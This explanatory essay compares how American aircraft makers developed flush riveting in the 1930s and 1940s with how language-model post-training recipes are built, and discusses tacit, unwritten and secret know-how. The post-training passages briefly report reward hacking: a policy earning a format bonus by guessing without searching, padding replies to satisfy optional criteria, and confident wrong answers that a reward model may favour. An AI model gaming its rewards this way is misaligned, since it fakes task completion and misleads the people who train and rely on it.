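# Flush riveting and the unwritten craft of language-model post-training

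## Riveted aircraft skins and post-trained language models

Flush riveting fastens an aircraft's metal skin with rivets whose heads lie level with the surface instead of sticking out into the airstream. American aircraft makers worked it out between about 1930 and 1950, largely on the shop floor. Post-training turns a language model that can only continue a piece of text into an assistant that answers questions, follows instructions and declines some requests. It includes all training after pretraining, the long first phase in which the model learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text.

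Flush riveting and language-model post-training both depend on knowledge that is often left unwritten, though they have little in common as technologies. A drawing of a flush-riveted joint left out much of what a factory had to know to make one that held, and a published account of a post-training run usually leaves out much of what another team would need to repeat it. The riveting problem was settled long ago, and a historian who had been an aeronautical engineer studied how that happened. Post-training teams are still working through their version of the problem.

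### Vincenti and engineering knowledge

Walter Vincenti (1917–2019) began his career in 1940 at the Ames laboratory of the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA), the US government's aviation research agency. He helped design the NACA's first sizable supersonic wind tunnel and then ran it. He became a professor at Stanford in 1957 and began to turn to history in the 1960s.

In *Walter G. Vincenti*, a memorial essay, the historian Joe Corn (2026) recalls that Vincenti had spent years in the laboratory producing a kind of knowledge that scientific research did not supply. Vincenti therefore rejected out of hand the usual view at the time, that engineers apply what scientists discover. His first book as a historian, written with the economic historian Nathan Rosenberg, was about the Britannia Bridge, a Victorian railway bridge in Wales made of two enormous iron box beams with the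 trains running inside them. When the builders tested such beams, the thin plates on top buckled locally under compression. Nobody had studied the problem, so they worked through it by experiment. Few engineers ever copied the bridge, but designers of cranes, ships' hulls and eventually aircraft used what its builders had learned about thin-walled structures.

In a 1997 interview, Invention & Technology's *What Engineers Know*, Vincenti described this process with a phrase from the psychologist Donald Campbell, "blind variation and selective retention". People who want really new knowledge have to try things without being able to foresee the results, though their trials aren't random because they first discard many ideas in their heads. He also thought it hard to find cases where theory came before practice. Thermodynamics, for example, grew out of attempts to explain steam engines that were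 already running.

Vincenti (1990), in *What engineers know and how they know it*, argued the general case through five studies from the history of aeronautics: the design of wing profiles, the handling qualities that pilots need, a method for calculating forces in a moving fluid, a decade of propeller tests, and flush riveting. The first four are mainly about design. The riveting chapter, titled "Design and Production", also covers production, and the way a rivet works explains why.

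### Why a rivet head matters

A solid rivet is a short metal pin with a head on one end. A worker drills a hole through two overlapping sheets, pushes the pin through and hammers the head while a heavy block called a bucking bar backs up the other end. The blows squash the tail against the bar, so the pin swells to fill the hole and the tail spreads into a second head. The two heads clamp the sheets together, and the body of the pin resists loads that would slide one sheet over the other. The job requires access to both sides and often a helper to hold the bar, according to EAA's *Hands, Mind, and Heart*, a guide for people who build their own aircraft.

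An ordinary rivet leaves a small dome on the outside of the skin. How much that costs depends on speed. The drag on a wing is

D = ½ρV²SC

where ρ is the density of the air, V the speed, S the wing area and C a coefficient that depends on the wing's shape and surface. In the experiments behind *The Effect of Rivet Heads*, NACA engineers fixed lead imitations of 1/8-inch rivet heads in rows along a large metal wing and put it in a wind tunnel. With nine rows on both surfaces, C went up by an amount that stayed constant at the higher speeds they tested. A constant rise in C means extra drag that grows with the square of speed, and extra engine power that grows with the cube. For a wing of 300 square feet at 200 miles per hour, the engineers put the penalty at 55 pounds of drag and 29 horsepower. That was an extrapolation, since their tests stopped at 120 miles per hour. At 100 miles per hour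 the same formula gives about 14 pounds and less than 4 horsepower, which a designer could reasonably ignore.

By the end of the 1930s, designers could no longer ignore the drag from rivets. Hood (1939) pointed out in *Surface Roughness and Wing Drag* that aeroplane speeds had practically doubled in eight or ten years, and most of the gain had come from cutting drag. Designers had started with the largest and most obvious sources, such as exposed engine cylinders and landing-gear struts. Once those were gone, rivets were among the next to deal with.

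A flush rivet has a cone-shaped head that sits in a matching recess in the skin, which the shop must form accurately at every hole. Plock (1941), in *Automatic Riveting in Aeroplane Construction*, counted no fewer than 250,000 rivets in a single Focke-Wulf Condor, a German four-engined aircraft. A translated manual, *Riveting Light Alloy Structures*, attributes 30 to 35 percent of the labour in an all-metal aircraft to riveting. So even a well-designed joint was useless if the shop could not make it quickly and consistently. Designers were limited to joints the shop could make, but their specifications also led the shop to look for new tools. Berlin (1939), in *Flush Riveting Considerations for Quantity Production*, set aerodynamics aside and asked which tools the work required and how to get them. This mutual influence between design and production distinguishes the riveting study from Vincenti's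 other four.

### From base model to assistant

Pretraining produces a base model. Suppose a user types, "My car burns 7 litres per 100 km and petrol costs €1.80 a litre. What will a 450 km trip cost?" A base model treats the question as the start of a document and continues it plausibly. It might produce three more sums from the same school worksheet, or a forum reply complaining about the price of petrol. It could also produce the correct answer, €56.70, as one of several plausible continuations.

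Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes first. Developers collect example conversations with good replies and put them in a fixed format that marks who is speaking. They then train the model to predict the replies one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The method is the same as in pretraining, except that usually only the assistant's side of the conversation counts towards the error. After this stage the model answers the question by working out 31.5 litres, multiplying by the price and stating a figure. It may still multiply incorrectly, or include so much advice about tyre pressure that the figure is hard to find.

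In the classic order, preference training is next. People, or another model, compare pairs of replies to the same question and mark the better one. From these judgments developers train a reward model, a second model that gives any reply a score. In the standard version the scores have to fit the formula

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

where r_A and r_B are the scores of the two replies. Equal scores mean an even chance, and a lead of 2 means that A should win about 88 percent of comparisons. Only the difference matters, so a score of 5 has no meaning by itself. The assistant then goes through reinforcement learning: it writes replies, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. A model in this position is called the policy. Developers often add a charge for drifting too far from a fixed copy of the starting model, because a policy can stumble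 on replies that score well without being any good. For the petrol question, a short reply with the total in the first line starts to win over the rambling one. A crisp and confident "€65.70" might win too, if the reward model does not do the sum.

Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks closes that gap. A program replaces the reward model. It compares the final figure with 56.70 and returns 1 or 0. The policy answers the same question many times, and the simplest scheme scores each answer as its reward minus the group's average. If 4 answers out of 16 are right, the average is 0.25, so each right answer gets +0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. If all 16 are right, or all wrong, every answer gets zero and the policy learns nothing from the question. After enough of this training, the policy gets such sums right much more often, typically by writing out more of the working first. The program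 doesn't check whether the reply is polite or readable.

### One recipe in detail

A recipe is the full set of choices behind a post-training run: the data, the order of the stages, the settings, the prompts and the rules for stopping. Chang, Cheng and colleagues at Amazon published an unusually complete one in *Rufus-Air* (2026). They trained GLM-4.5-Air-Base, a public base model with 106 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), in eight stages. They departed from the classic order by using the most reliable rewards early and the reward model last. A policy can game a learned score more easily, so they wanted to train against the reward model only briefly.

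| Stage | What scores the replies | Prompts per round | Replies per prompt | Learning rate | Length limit (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | nothing; the model imitates examples | 4,096 examples | n/a | 5×10⁻⁵, falling to 5×10⁻⁶ | 128K |
| Reasoning | programs that check the answer | 256 | 16 | 1×10⁻⁶ | 30K |
| Coding | software tests | 128, later 64 | 64 | 1×10⁻⁶ | 64K, later 128K |
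| Instruction following | programs and a language model as judge | 256 | 16 | 1.5×10⁻⁶ | 16K |
| General tool use | a program that inspects the end state | 48 | 64 | 1×10⁻⁶ | 32K |
| Coding with tools | the task's own tests | 32 | 32 | 1×10⁻⁶ | 60K |
| Web search | a language model as judge | 32 | 16 | 3×10⁻⁶ | 128K |
| Preference training | a reward model, with a penalty for length | 768 | 5 | 1×10⁻⁶ | 30K |

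The learning rate sets how far each update moves the model. Each cell in the table records a decision, but the table leaves out most of the decisions the team made. The fine-tuning stage alone uses 9 million examples from 17 public datasets, which someone had to choose. The run lasted 7,112 steps, but the team carried forward the model from step 3,799 because its test scores had stopped improving long before the end. The same reason would have justified using any version saved after the scores leveled off.

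Other choices were responses to something that went wrong. In the web-search stage, the team at first gave a small bonus for putting the answer in the required format. The policy learned to get the bonus by guessing without searching, so the team removed it. In the instruction-following stage, the team tried scoring replies on optional criteria as well as strict requirements, and got long, repetitive replies that tried to satisfy as many criteria as possible. The final settings include neither the bonus nor the optional criteria, so someone who had only those settings would not know that the team had tried them.

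Testing each choice separately would take a lot of computing time, since the fine-tuning run occupied 512 graphics processors for about 13 days. Chang and colleagues therefore ran ablations, experiments that remove or change one part of a recipe, on some choices and relied on experience for others. They describe their order of stages as "one that worked, not one shown to be optimal", and they carried over one piece of it from earlier experiments.

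Two other finished models started from the same base as Rufus-Air, so it is easier than usual to judge how much the recipe matters. They are GLM-4.5-Air, from the base model's developer, and INTELLECT-3, from Prime Intellect. On IFBench, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions about form and wording, Chang and colleagues measured 76.9 percent for Rufus-Air, 33.6 for GLM-4.5-Air and 29.3 for INTELLECT-3. The models' scores on the 2025 edition of a well-known mathematics competition were close, at 88.3, 84.2 and 83.8. GLM-4.5-Air did better than Rufus-Air in creative writing. Amazon ran all these tests itself, and the three teams used different data as well as different methods, so the gaps cannot be attributed to know-how alone. The gaps do show how differently models can behave after identical pretraining.

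Developers also rely on post-training to determine what a model refuses to do and whose instructions it puts first. In the Amazon recipe, only the last stage explicitly evaluates final replies for harmful content, using the reward model, the kind of reward the team considered most open to gaming. That stage was also sensitive to the choice of prompts. With one unfiltered set, the policy got noticeably worse at coding and following instructions.

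Chang and colleagues wrote a long account because they think the details a team would need are "the least disclosed" part of most reports. It is unclear how much of what makes a recipe work is written down anywhere, even inside companies, and how much exists only in the habits and memories of the people who ran it. If much of it is unwritten, a team trying to reproduce a model's good behaviour could copy every published setting and still fail. An auditor trying to find out why a model refuses one request and grants another would face a similar problem.

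## How American aircraft makers learned to rivet flush

A shop can make the conical recess for a flush rivet's head by countersinking, which cuts the cone out of the sheet, or by dimpling, which presses the sheet into a cone without removing metal. In the 1930s American makers had to work out where to use each method, how steep the cone should be, and how to drive the rivet so that it finished tight and level with the skin. Government engineers began testing joints while the factories were still changing their methods. Their reports let us distinguish, at least roughly, the questions settled by testing from those the shops settled themselves.

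### Cutting a cone or pressing one

To countersink, a worker drills a hole of the rivet's diameter through both sheets, scrapes off the burrs and runs a conical cutter into the hole in the outer sheet. The depth of this recess must be accurate to within a few thousandths of an inch. People who build their own aircraft now use a cutter with an adjustable stop, which EAA says cuts every recess to the same depth. The worker then inserts the rivet from the outside and drives it.

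Dimpling starts with the same drilling and deburring. The worker then squeezes the sheet between a male and a female die, which press the metal around the hole down into a cone. This cone nests in a matching one in the sheet underneath, or in a countersunk recess if that sheet is thick enough. Pressing can leave the hole slightly out of shape, so the patent *Rivet and riveted structure* suggests running a drill through it afterwards to make it smooth and cylindrical again.

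How deep the recess must be follows from the shape of the head. The head widens from the shank diameter d to the head diameter D, half of the difference on each side, and its side slopes at half the head angle θ. Its depth is therefore

h = (D − d) / (2 tan(θ/2))

In 1942, two American makers were using rivets with a 78° head 1.60 times as wide as the shank. For a 1/8-inch rivet of this shape, the head diameter D is 0.200 inch, the difference between head and shank diameters, D − d, is 0.075 inch, and tan 39° is 0.81, so the head depth h is about 0.046 inch. A skin 0.064 inch thick can take a recess that deep and still have 0.018 inch of straight-sided hole below it. In a skin 0.040 inch thick, the cutter goes right through and leaves a sharp-rimmed hole about 0.135 inch across on the far side, wider than the shank.

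That rim can damage the rivet. In *Impact Properties at Different Temperatures of Flush-Riveted Joints for Aircraft*, Maney and Wyly (1945) loaded joints slowly and watched how they failed. With a thick plate and a small rivet, the shank sheared cleanly. With a thin plate and a large rivet, the edges of the countersunk head curled up, the rivet tilted, and the sharp edge of the plate cut partly through the shank.

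Dimpling therefore suits thin skins better. The nested cones also hold each other sideways, so the sheet carries some of the load the rivet would otherwise carry alone. Builders still prefer it. In Kitplanes' *The Master's Kiss*, a builder with a 0.032-inch skin dimples about 99 percent of the holes and countersinks only where the structure underneath gets in the way. The drawbacks are that the shop must get a die to both sides of the sheet, and that the dies stretch the metal at the rim of the hole, where it can crack.

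### Hall, Hughes and other claimants

Charles Ward Hall probably has the best claim to have flown flush rivets first. Hall, who had designed tall buildings, founded the Hall Aluminum Aircraft Company in Buffalo in 1927. American Heritage's *Airplane* (2025) credits him with pioneering riveted structures in Alclad, an aluminium alloy sheet coated on both sides with purer, corrosion-resistant aluminium. Earlier makers of metal aircraft had bolted the parts together, which took a lot of labour. Hall acquired or developed his own presses and machine tools, and his first "semi-portable" rivet gun weighed 136 pounds. His PH-1 flying boat may have been the first aircraft whose rivet heads did not stick out. Monroe Engineering's *Who Invented The Rivet*, a supplier's short history, dates the flying boat to 1929 and says that Hall had submitted a patent proposal for a flush rivet in 1926.

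Popular accounts often name Howard Hughes instead, because his H-1 racer of 1935 had flush rivets and he was good at publicity. If Monroe Engineering's dates are right, Hall was six years ahead of him. De Bergue, a Manchester firm that made squeeze riveters for aircraft work, also has a claim. It had a patented process for a flat riveted surface by 1931, according to *Recent Technical Developments* (1931). Vladimir Pavlecka became head of structural research at Douglas in 1934, and the New York Times reported his patent on a countersunk-rivet method in March 1941.

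Hall, De Bergue and Hughes were each first at something different. Hall had a flying boat, De Bergue had a process to sell, and Hughes had a single racing aeroplane, on which a few patient mechanics could take great care over every hole. None of this shows that an ordinary factory could do the work at an ordinary pace.

Vincenti credits several companies with developing flush riveting. According to *Invention of Flush Riveting*, a forum summary by the amateur aircraft builder terrye, his chapter traces the work of Hall, Douglas, Northrop, Bell and Curtiss-Wright, with help from the NACA, and does not mention Hughes as the inventor. The companies' early rivet heads had angles ranging from 78° to 130°. Shops needed new tools for countersinking and dimpling, new rivet sets (the shaped pieces that bear on the rivet during driving) and machines that squeezed a rivet instead of hammering it. Another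 builder in the same discussion, who had studied under Vincenti, was surprised to learn how much trouble this now routine job had once caused.

Berlin described some of that trouble from the production side in 1939. He and his co-author Rossmann used time studies extensively and stayed in close contact with the production departments. They had to consider appearance, strength, processing, cost and sources of equipment together, and they often found that a condition nobody had thought important needed its own investigation. Berlin concluded that flush riveting in quantity need not be excessively expensive, though some in the industry held that it always would be. He had a great deal of production detail to draw on, but he left strength out of the paper, so a reader could learn from it how to equip a factory for flush riveting but not whether the joints would hold.

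### Five makers and three head angles

The National Bureau of Standards, the federal measurement laboratory, tested the strength of riveted joints for the NACA. Brueggeman (1936) began with riveting technique, because a joint's strength could depend on how hard the riveter drove the rivet as well as on the shape of the head and the ratio of rivet diameter to sheet thickness. Engineers needed a consistent way to make specimens before they could compare designs.

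Four years later, *Mechanical Properties of Flush-Riveted Joints* (Brueggeman and Roop, 1940) reported a much larger programme, which broke 865 specimens covering seven types of rivet and 18 types of joint. Dimpled joints were appreciably stronger than both countersunk joints and joints with ordinary protruding heads, so the smoother joint could also be the stronger one. The advice to dimple was sound but incomplete, because the strength of a dimpled joint varied greatly with the details of its construction, and some of the sheets had cracked.

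The details varied from company to company, so the Bureau asked the companies for sample joints. Brueggeman (1942), in *Mechanical Properties of Flush-Riveted Joints Submitted by Five Airplane Manufacturers*, reported on the first five of a planned 15 companies. Each company built specimens to the same specification with its own rivets, tools and methods. The testing machine pulled overlapping sheets along their length in four types of specimen, so that the rivets resisted shear, and pulled the sheets straight apart in two more. Other specimens were made to be cut open or to have their cracks counted.

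To measure slip, the testers scratched a line with a razor blade across the edges of the overlapping sheets. They loaded the joint, removed almost all the load, and measured through a microscope how far the two halves of the line had separated, then repeated this at a higher load. The method detected permanent movement, which could occur long before a joint broke.

Brueggeman identified the makers only by report number, so readers cannot match his results to Douglas, Bell or any other maker. One company had two numbers, one for its countersunk specimens and one for its dimpled specimens. In the table, d is the diameter of the rivet's shank, and the plain-cone depth comes from the formula above.

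| Report | Head angle | Head diameter | Head depth | Plain-cone depth | Where the maker did best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 5 | 115° | 2.05d | 0.37d | 0.33d | strongest dimpled joints when pulled straight apart |
| 2 | 78° | 1.60d | 0.37d | 0.37d | among the least slip in countersunk joints |
| 3 | 115° | 1.50d | 0.29d | 0.16d | among the least slip in countersunk joints |
| 4 | 78° | 1.60d | 0.37d | 0.37d | least slip in two of four dimpled shear types |
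| 6 | 100° | 1.83d | 0.37d | 0.35d | least slip in the other two dimpled shear types |

No maker or head angle came first in every test. The 78° and 100° heads shared first place for resisting slip in the four types of dimpled shear joint, and one or the other had the highest breaking strength in each type. When the load pulled the sheets apart, the 115° head did best. The laboratory's work also had an unwritten part, since Brueggeman openly said that he ranked the makers by "personal judgment" where the points on his graphs were scattered or the order changed with the thickness of the sheet.

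Four of the five makers used heads of the same depth, 0.37d. A wider angle would otherwise give a shallower head, which would suit thin sheet, but the makers with wider angles had also made the head wider. The 100° and 115° heads were deeper than a plain cone would be, most obviously in report 3. A short straight rim around the edge would explain the difference.

The table compares five companies' whole ways of working, not just their head angles. The makers also used different dies and driving methods, and three of them used stronger alloys for some of the larger rivets. The stronger alloy clearly reduced slip and raised strength in report 4 but made little difference in report 5. Because the companies differed in so many ways, Brueggeman could not have said how the 100° maker would have done with 78° rivets.

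The most revealing result is that only the specimens in report 2 had radial cracks at the rivet holes. Each maker's crack specimens were pairs of dimpled sheets joined by 50 rivets, which the testers drilled out to examine the holes. In report 2, they found radial cracks at 8 percent of the holes in the thinner specimen, which had 1/8-inch rivets, and at 62 percent in the thicker one, which had 3/16-inch rivets. Most of the cracks were very small, but a few ran almost to the rim of the dimple.

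The makers in reports 2 and 4 both used a 78° angle, which bends the sheet further than a shallower cone does, but of the two, only maker 2 had these cracks. The tool drawings both companies sent in showed similar dies and practice. One recorded difference is that maker 4 said it used bare alloy sheet and maker 2 said it used Alclad, but the other makers used Alclad without cracking it. The cause could have been the condition of a die, the finish of the drilled holes, the speed of the squeeze or a bad batch of sheet. Someone in maker 4's shop may also have known a way to avoid the cracks that the drawings did not show.

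Even where nothing had cracked, the specimens showed choices workers had made at the bench. Workers had apparently dimpled the sheets separately, using a wider die angle for the lower sheet so that the upper cone would fit inside it. They also seem to have reamed a few holes after dimpling, probably to line them up. Maker 1 had cut a 120° recess for its 115° rivets, which left a visible wedge-shaped gap.

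### Tight or flush

Brueggeman compared finished joints. Four months later, Lundquist and Gottlieb (1942), two engineers at the NACA's Langley laboratory, studied how the rivets were driven. In *A Study of the Tightness and Flushness of Machine-Countersunk Rivets for Aircraft*, they investigated why flush rivets on real aircraft were often neither tight nor quite level with the skin. They riveted overlapping aluminium-alloy sheets with 1/8-inch rivets in five ways.

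In methods A to D the rivet had a ready-made countersunk head and went in from the outside:

- A: the head rested on a flat plate and a worker struck the other end with a hand hammer.
- B: the same arrangement, with a vibrating gun in place of the hammer.
- C: the gun struck the head while a bucking bar backed up the other end.
- D: a pneumatic machine squeezed the rivet from both ends.

In Method E, a worker reversed the rivet, inserting an ordinary round-headed one from the inside and driving it with a gun while the bar pushed the plain end of the shank into the countersunk hole on the outside. The shank swelled to fill the countersink from the bottom up. A milling tool then cut off any metal that stood above the skin.

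In methods A to D, the height of the rivet head above the skin before riveting mattered most. Lundquist and Gottlieb called this height h_b and measured it with a dial gauge marked in ten-thousandths of an inch. It is positive when the head is taller than the hole is deep and negative when the head starts below the surface.

They also used two measures of strength. The maximum load is the most a joint will carry before it fails. The yield load, as they defined it, is the load per rivet that leaves the sheets permanently displaced by 4 percent of the rivet's diameter, or 0.005 inch for these rivets. They admitted that the 4 percent figure was arbitrary.

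The joints that did better on one measure did worse on the other. Rivets that started below the surface had higher maximum loads but began to slip permanently at loads near zero. Rivets that started above the surface failed at somewhat lower loads but did not begin to slip until the load reached a fairly large proportion of the maximum. An engineer who looked only at breaking strength would have told the shop to start its rivets below the surface, and the skin would have worked loose in service.

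Lundquist and Gottlieb chose yield load and flushness as the proper tests for joints on the outside of an aircraft. This was a reasonable judgment about use, because an aircraft's skin is loaded repeatedly, and a joint that has shifted under a small fraction of its breaking load may already be unfit for service. They could not have settled the choice by measurement, because the figures for yield load and breaking load were both correct.

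A rivet head that started low ended up roughly level with the skin but loose, while one that started high ended up tight but still stood above the skin by about as much as before. In principle, starting exactly level would make the joint both tight and flush, but the rivet head and the hole would both need very small tolerances. Even when h_b was essentially zero, the Langley joints had a shallow ring-shaped depression around each head. The practical answer was to start high, drive the rivet tight and then mill off the excess. The milling reduced the strength only slightly.

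Method E had the highest yield and maximum loads of the five, probably because it filled the hole most completely. After milling and final finishing, nobody could find the rivets by inspecting the bare metal. Painting the skin and rubbing it down also hid milled rivets. By December, when Gottlieb (1942) published further results in *Test data on shear strength of machine countersunk-riveted joints*, the method was known as the "NACA flush-riveting procedure".

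Method E was not the best on every measure. At Northwestern University, Maney and Wyly hit joints with a pendulum hammer and measured the energy needed to break them. They compared methods E and C at three head heights, using 3/32-inch rivets in plates 0.064 inch thick. Method E joints were the weakest. The strongest joints had rivets whose heads started 0.003 inch below the surface, the kind that Lundquist and Gottlieb had found loose. At room temperature, these joints absorbed about 45 percent more energy than those whose rivet heads started 0.010 inch above the surface. In a cold room at −50 to −70°F, all the joints were stronger, but method E was still the weakest.

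Maney and Wyly's explanation was that a slightly loose rivet can bend and turn before it shears, which absorbs energy. They found no correlation between a joint's static strength and the energy it could absorb, but they could predict that energy from a slow test by recording the whole curve of load against movement and measuring the area under it. Engineers had been recording only the peak load, which wasn't enough to predict the energy.

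So changing the starting height of a rivet head by 0.013 inch, about the thickness of three or four sheets of paper, could make a joint better under one kind of load and worse under another. The better height for a design depended on the loads the aircraft would face.

### What the shops still had to judge

Lundquist and Gottlieb gave no figure for the force used in any of their five methods. Their squeezed rivets, method D, had slightly lower yield loads than the hammered ones, and they could not say why. Squeezing might always have that effect, or they might not have squeezed hard enough, and they left the question for further tests. A riveter with a vibrating gun also had to judge force, deciding at every hole how hard to lean on the gun and when to stop. EAA still calls riveting "an acquired skill" that comes with practice.

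A driven rivet's appearance was not much help in judging its quality. A forum thread titled *tip bad looking driven rivet maybe press on* quotes a 1941 technical document on aluminium in aircraft, which called the standards for driven rivets "frequently uncertain". It described a set of imperfect rivets whose tensile strengths were all within five percent of the strongest. It advised against replacing a rivet for small surface cracks or a slightly irregular head, since a second rivet in the same hole was likely to be worse. Conversely, Lundquist and Gottlieb had found that, before milling, the rivet that looked more nearly flush was the looser one.

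On this evidence, the shops settled more of the method than the laboratories did. When Brueggeman's specimens arrived, all the makers already had working dies, cutters and driving techniques, so he could only compare what they had developed. The shops had also dealt with the questions that decided whether flush riveting was affordable, such as how long each operation took and which machines could reach the work. Laboratory testing revealed defects that nobody could see by looking at a finished wing, such as a permanent slip of five thousandths of an inch or a crack under a rivet head. Without the microscope and the dial gauge, a shop could have gone on making smooth but loose joints without knowing it.

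The tests also explained a practice that a good riveter might have known only as a habit. Lundquist and Gottlieb showed that leaving the head a little high helps because it forces metal into the hole. With that explanation, a shop can choose a height, specify it and check it. *Rivet and method of making joints therewith* describes a rivet based on a similar idea, with a slightly domed head that fills the dimple when a worker drives it flat.

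Wartime production increased the need for written instructions. The education department of the Douglas Aircraft Company published *Job instruction* (1943), a 23-page illustrated booklet on riveting. Toolmakers also built part of the skill into equipment. *Dimpling Mandrel* (Fischer, 1948), a patent filed in 1944 for Chicago Pneumatic, describes a device in which a powered pin passes through the rivet hole and draws the two dies together on the sheet, so the operator no longer had to line them up by eye. Some of the knack survived. The Kitplanes builder finishes each dimple by turning a countersinking bit in it by hand, just enough to shave off a sliver of metal, a trick he learned from a master builder.

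### How 100 degrees became the usual angle

Only one of Brueggeman's five makers used a 100° head. By 1944 the 100° rivet (part number AN426) was one of two standard types, along with the 78° rivet (AN425). *Tensile Tests of NACA and Conventional Machine-Countersunk Flush Rivets* (Mandel and Bartone, 1944) compared the two by measuring the force needed to pull two riveted sheets apart.

On a 1/8-inch rivet, the 78° head was 0.062 inch deep and the 100° head 0.042 inch. By the formula, both heads were about 0.225 inch wide. The wider angle therefore made the standard head a third shallower without changing its diameter, which had not been the case for most of the 1942 heads. A shop could countersink a 0.051-inch skin for the 100° rivet without cutting through it, but the 78° rivet needed a 0.064-inch skin.

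In sheet 0.081 inch thick, the 1/8-inch rivet held 714 pounds with a 78° head and 515 pounds with the shallower 100° head. The 78° head eventually pulled through the sheet, while the 100° head sheared off. Mandel and Bartone found the 78° rivet stronger whenever the sheet was thicker than about four-tenths of the rivet's diameter, and they attributed the advantage to its deeper head.

The 78° head was the better choice on tensile strength alone, but the 100° head became standard, probably because aircraft skins are thin. The 100° head could be countersunk into thinner sheet. Dimpling for it also strained the metal less, because the sheet had to bend only 40° from flat, compared with 51° for the 78° head. This explanation is an inference from the geometry. Neither Brueggeman nor Mandel and Bartone recommended 100° over the alternatives, and it is unclear who first proposed it as a standard,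 or why.

The NACA's own procedure, if anything, favoured a steeper cone. Lundquist and Gottlieb tried method E with 100° holes in 1942, but so wide a recess needed a longer rivet shank, and they could not fill it consistently. They therefore limited their programme to 82° and below. Two years later, Mandel and Bartone included 100° holes made by the same method, but did not say what had changed. Two more years of practice at Langley may explain the difference.

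Not every tool matched the agreed angle. Mandel and Bartone cut the recesses for their 78° rivets with an 82° cutter. The NASA fastener manual reproduced in Engineering Library's *Rivets and Lockbolts* gives 82° and 100° as the common countersunk angles, though angles can range from 60° to 120°. It lists the 100° aluminium rivet as MS20426, which keeps the last three digits of AN426.

Engineers eventually treated the angle of the rivet head as settled. The NACA study *Fatigue and Static Tests of Flush Riveted Joints* describes 190 joints made for fatigue testing. Some were countersunk and others dimpled, and the kind of sheet and the rivet spacing varied, but every rivet had a 100° head.

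## Tacit, unwritten and secret knowledge

Lundquist and Gottlieb gave no figure for the force their riveters used, and companies that post-train models often keep the proportions of their training data secret. Either omission can prevent someone from repeating the work. A company could quickly publish its proportions, but a riveter trying to describe the right pressure might manage only "firm, but not too firm".

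Knowledge is tacit when a person can use it skillfully but cannot fully put it into words. It is merely unwritten when someone could put it into words but nobody has, and secret when those who have it keep it from outsiders. Lore, the working knowledge that practitioners share without a full written statement, is usually a mixture of these. An outsider can get unwritten knowledge by asking the right questions and secret knowledge by persuading its owners to disclose it. Acquiring tacit knowledge usually takes practice, preferably beside someone who already has the skill.

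### Knowing how and knowing that

Much of the vocabulary comes from the British philosopher Gilbert Ryle. His *Knowing How and Knowing That* (1946) attacked the view that an action is intelligent only because the person doing it first considers some truth about how to act. Ryle imagined a strong chess player who tells a weak one every rule, maxim and trick he can think of. The weak player memorises them all but still plays badly, because he doesn't see which maxim fits the position or how to apply it. Giving him a further maxim about when to use the others won't help, because he would have to know how to apply that one too.

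Ryle concluded that knowing how to do something does not consist of knowing enough truths about it. A good experimentalist uses her skill when she runs experiments, whether or not she can lecture on it.

Ryle thought it "always possible in principle, if not in practice" to explain why a skilled person tends to succeed. Logicians, for instance, wrote down rules of inference that people had long been using. But he denied that having the description amounts to having the skill. A riveter who could explain everything she did would still have know-how, but none of it would be tacit.

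Philosophers still argue about whether knowing how is a kind of knowing that. Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson hold that it is, and that a person who knows how to do something grasps a truth in a particular, practical way. Julia Tanney, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Some Problems in Contemporary Work on Knowing-How and Knowing-That*, replies that people can grasp a truth properly or improperly, so the regress starts again. She points out that even following a recipe is an achievement, since it takes practice and people sometimes get it wrong. Snowdon, in *Knowing How and Knowing That*, questions whether there are two types of knowledge, and Kremer, in *Ryle's "Intellectualist Legend" in Historical Context*, reads Ryle as taking a third way between the two camps. Shops and laboratories don't need to settle the dispute, because all sides can accept that a person may memorise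 instructions and still fail to carry them out.

### What an expert cannot tell

Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, argued in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". For example, people can pick out a familiar face among thousands without being able to say how. His claim is about the person who has the knowledge, and it leaves open whether an observer could describe what that person cannot.

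A tutoring experiment suggests that an observer can sometimes explain experts' skill better than the experts can. In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) showed people who had never tutored mathematics short exchanges that ended with a pupil's mistake, and asked them to write the tutor's next reply. One group used a three-step guide that earlier researchers had drawn from interviews with expert tutors. Other groups used guides that the language model GPT-4o had written, in some cases after reading real exchanges with the experts' replies. Each group had 85 to 99 people after exclusions.

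Novices whose guide came from the experts' behaviour closed more of the gap with the experts than novices who used the experts' own account. The model had mainly learned how the experts phrased things. The comparison wasn't entirely even, because the experts' guide had a fixed three-step form, and Cho and colleagues list a flexible format among the conditions for a useful guide. They also used GPT-4o to rate replies, with experienced tutors rating a sample of 40 as a check.

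If the result holds up, the experts' skill was tacit for them but could still be put into words. The Langley engineers had likewise explained why a riveter might leave the head slightly high. Knowledge is therefore tacit for a particular person at a particular time, and it may stop being tacit once somebody takes measurements.

### Descriptions, instructions and methods

Vincenti used three categories of knowledge. Descriptive knowledge is about how things are, such as the load at which a particular rivet fails. Prescriptive knowledge is about how to achieve some end, such as how deep to cut the recess. Tacit knowledge includes the feel that riveters developed for how hard to press. Using Ryle's distinction, he counted descriptive and prescriptive knowledge as knowing that, and prescriptive and tacit knowledge as knowing how. Prescriptive knowledge falls under both, so he was not simply separating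 written knowledge from manual skill.

Turning a description into an instruction is easy but requires a purpose. For example, the 78° head was stronger in tests, but that did not make it the right choice for thin skins.

Vincenti also sorted engineering knowledge by subject into six groups. The last, "design instrumentalities", is a catch-all for ways of going about design, and *The Nature of Technological Knowledge* equates it with procedural knowledge. Stacey, Eckert and colleagues, in *Methods as a form of engineering knowledge* (2025), find this inadequate. The only methods they found in Vincenti's scheme were very general problem-solving strategies, with little of what engineers are taught about how to proceed. They propose a separate category for methods, whose core is explicit knowledge of how to reach a result, in the form of procedures that people can write down and teach.

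Stacey and colleagues class how-to knowledge as knowing that, rather than as Ryle's knowing how, because a person who has it knows that certain steps lead to a certain result. Carrying out the steps also takes know-how.

Most published post-training recipes are how-to knowledge in this sense, but they tend to cover some parts of a method more fully than others. One account that Stacey and colleagues discuss divides a method into its goal, its procedure, its rationale, the circumstances it suits and the general outlook behind it. The table of stages for Amazon's Rufus-Air is nearly all procedure. It shows that the web-search stage used three times the learning rate of most other stages, but not why.

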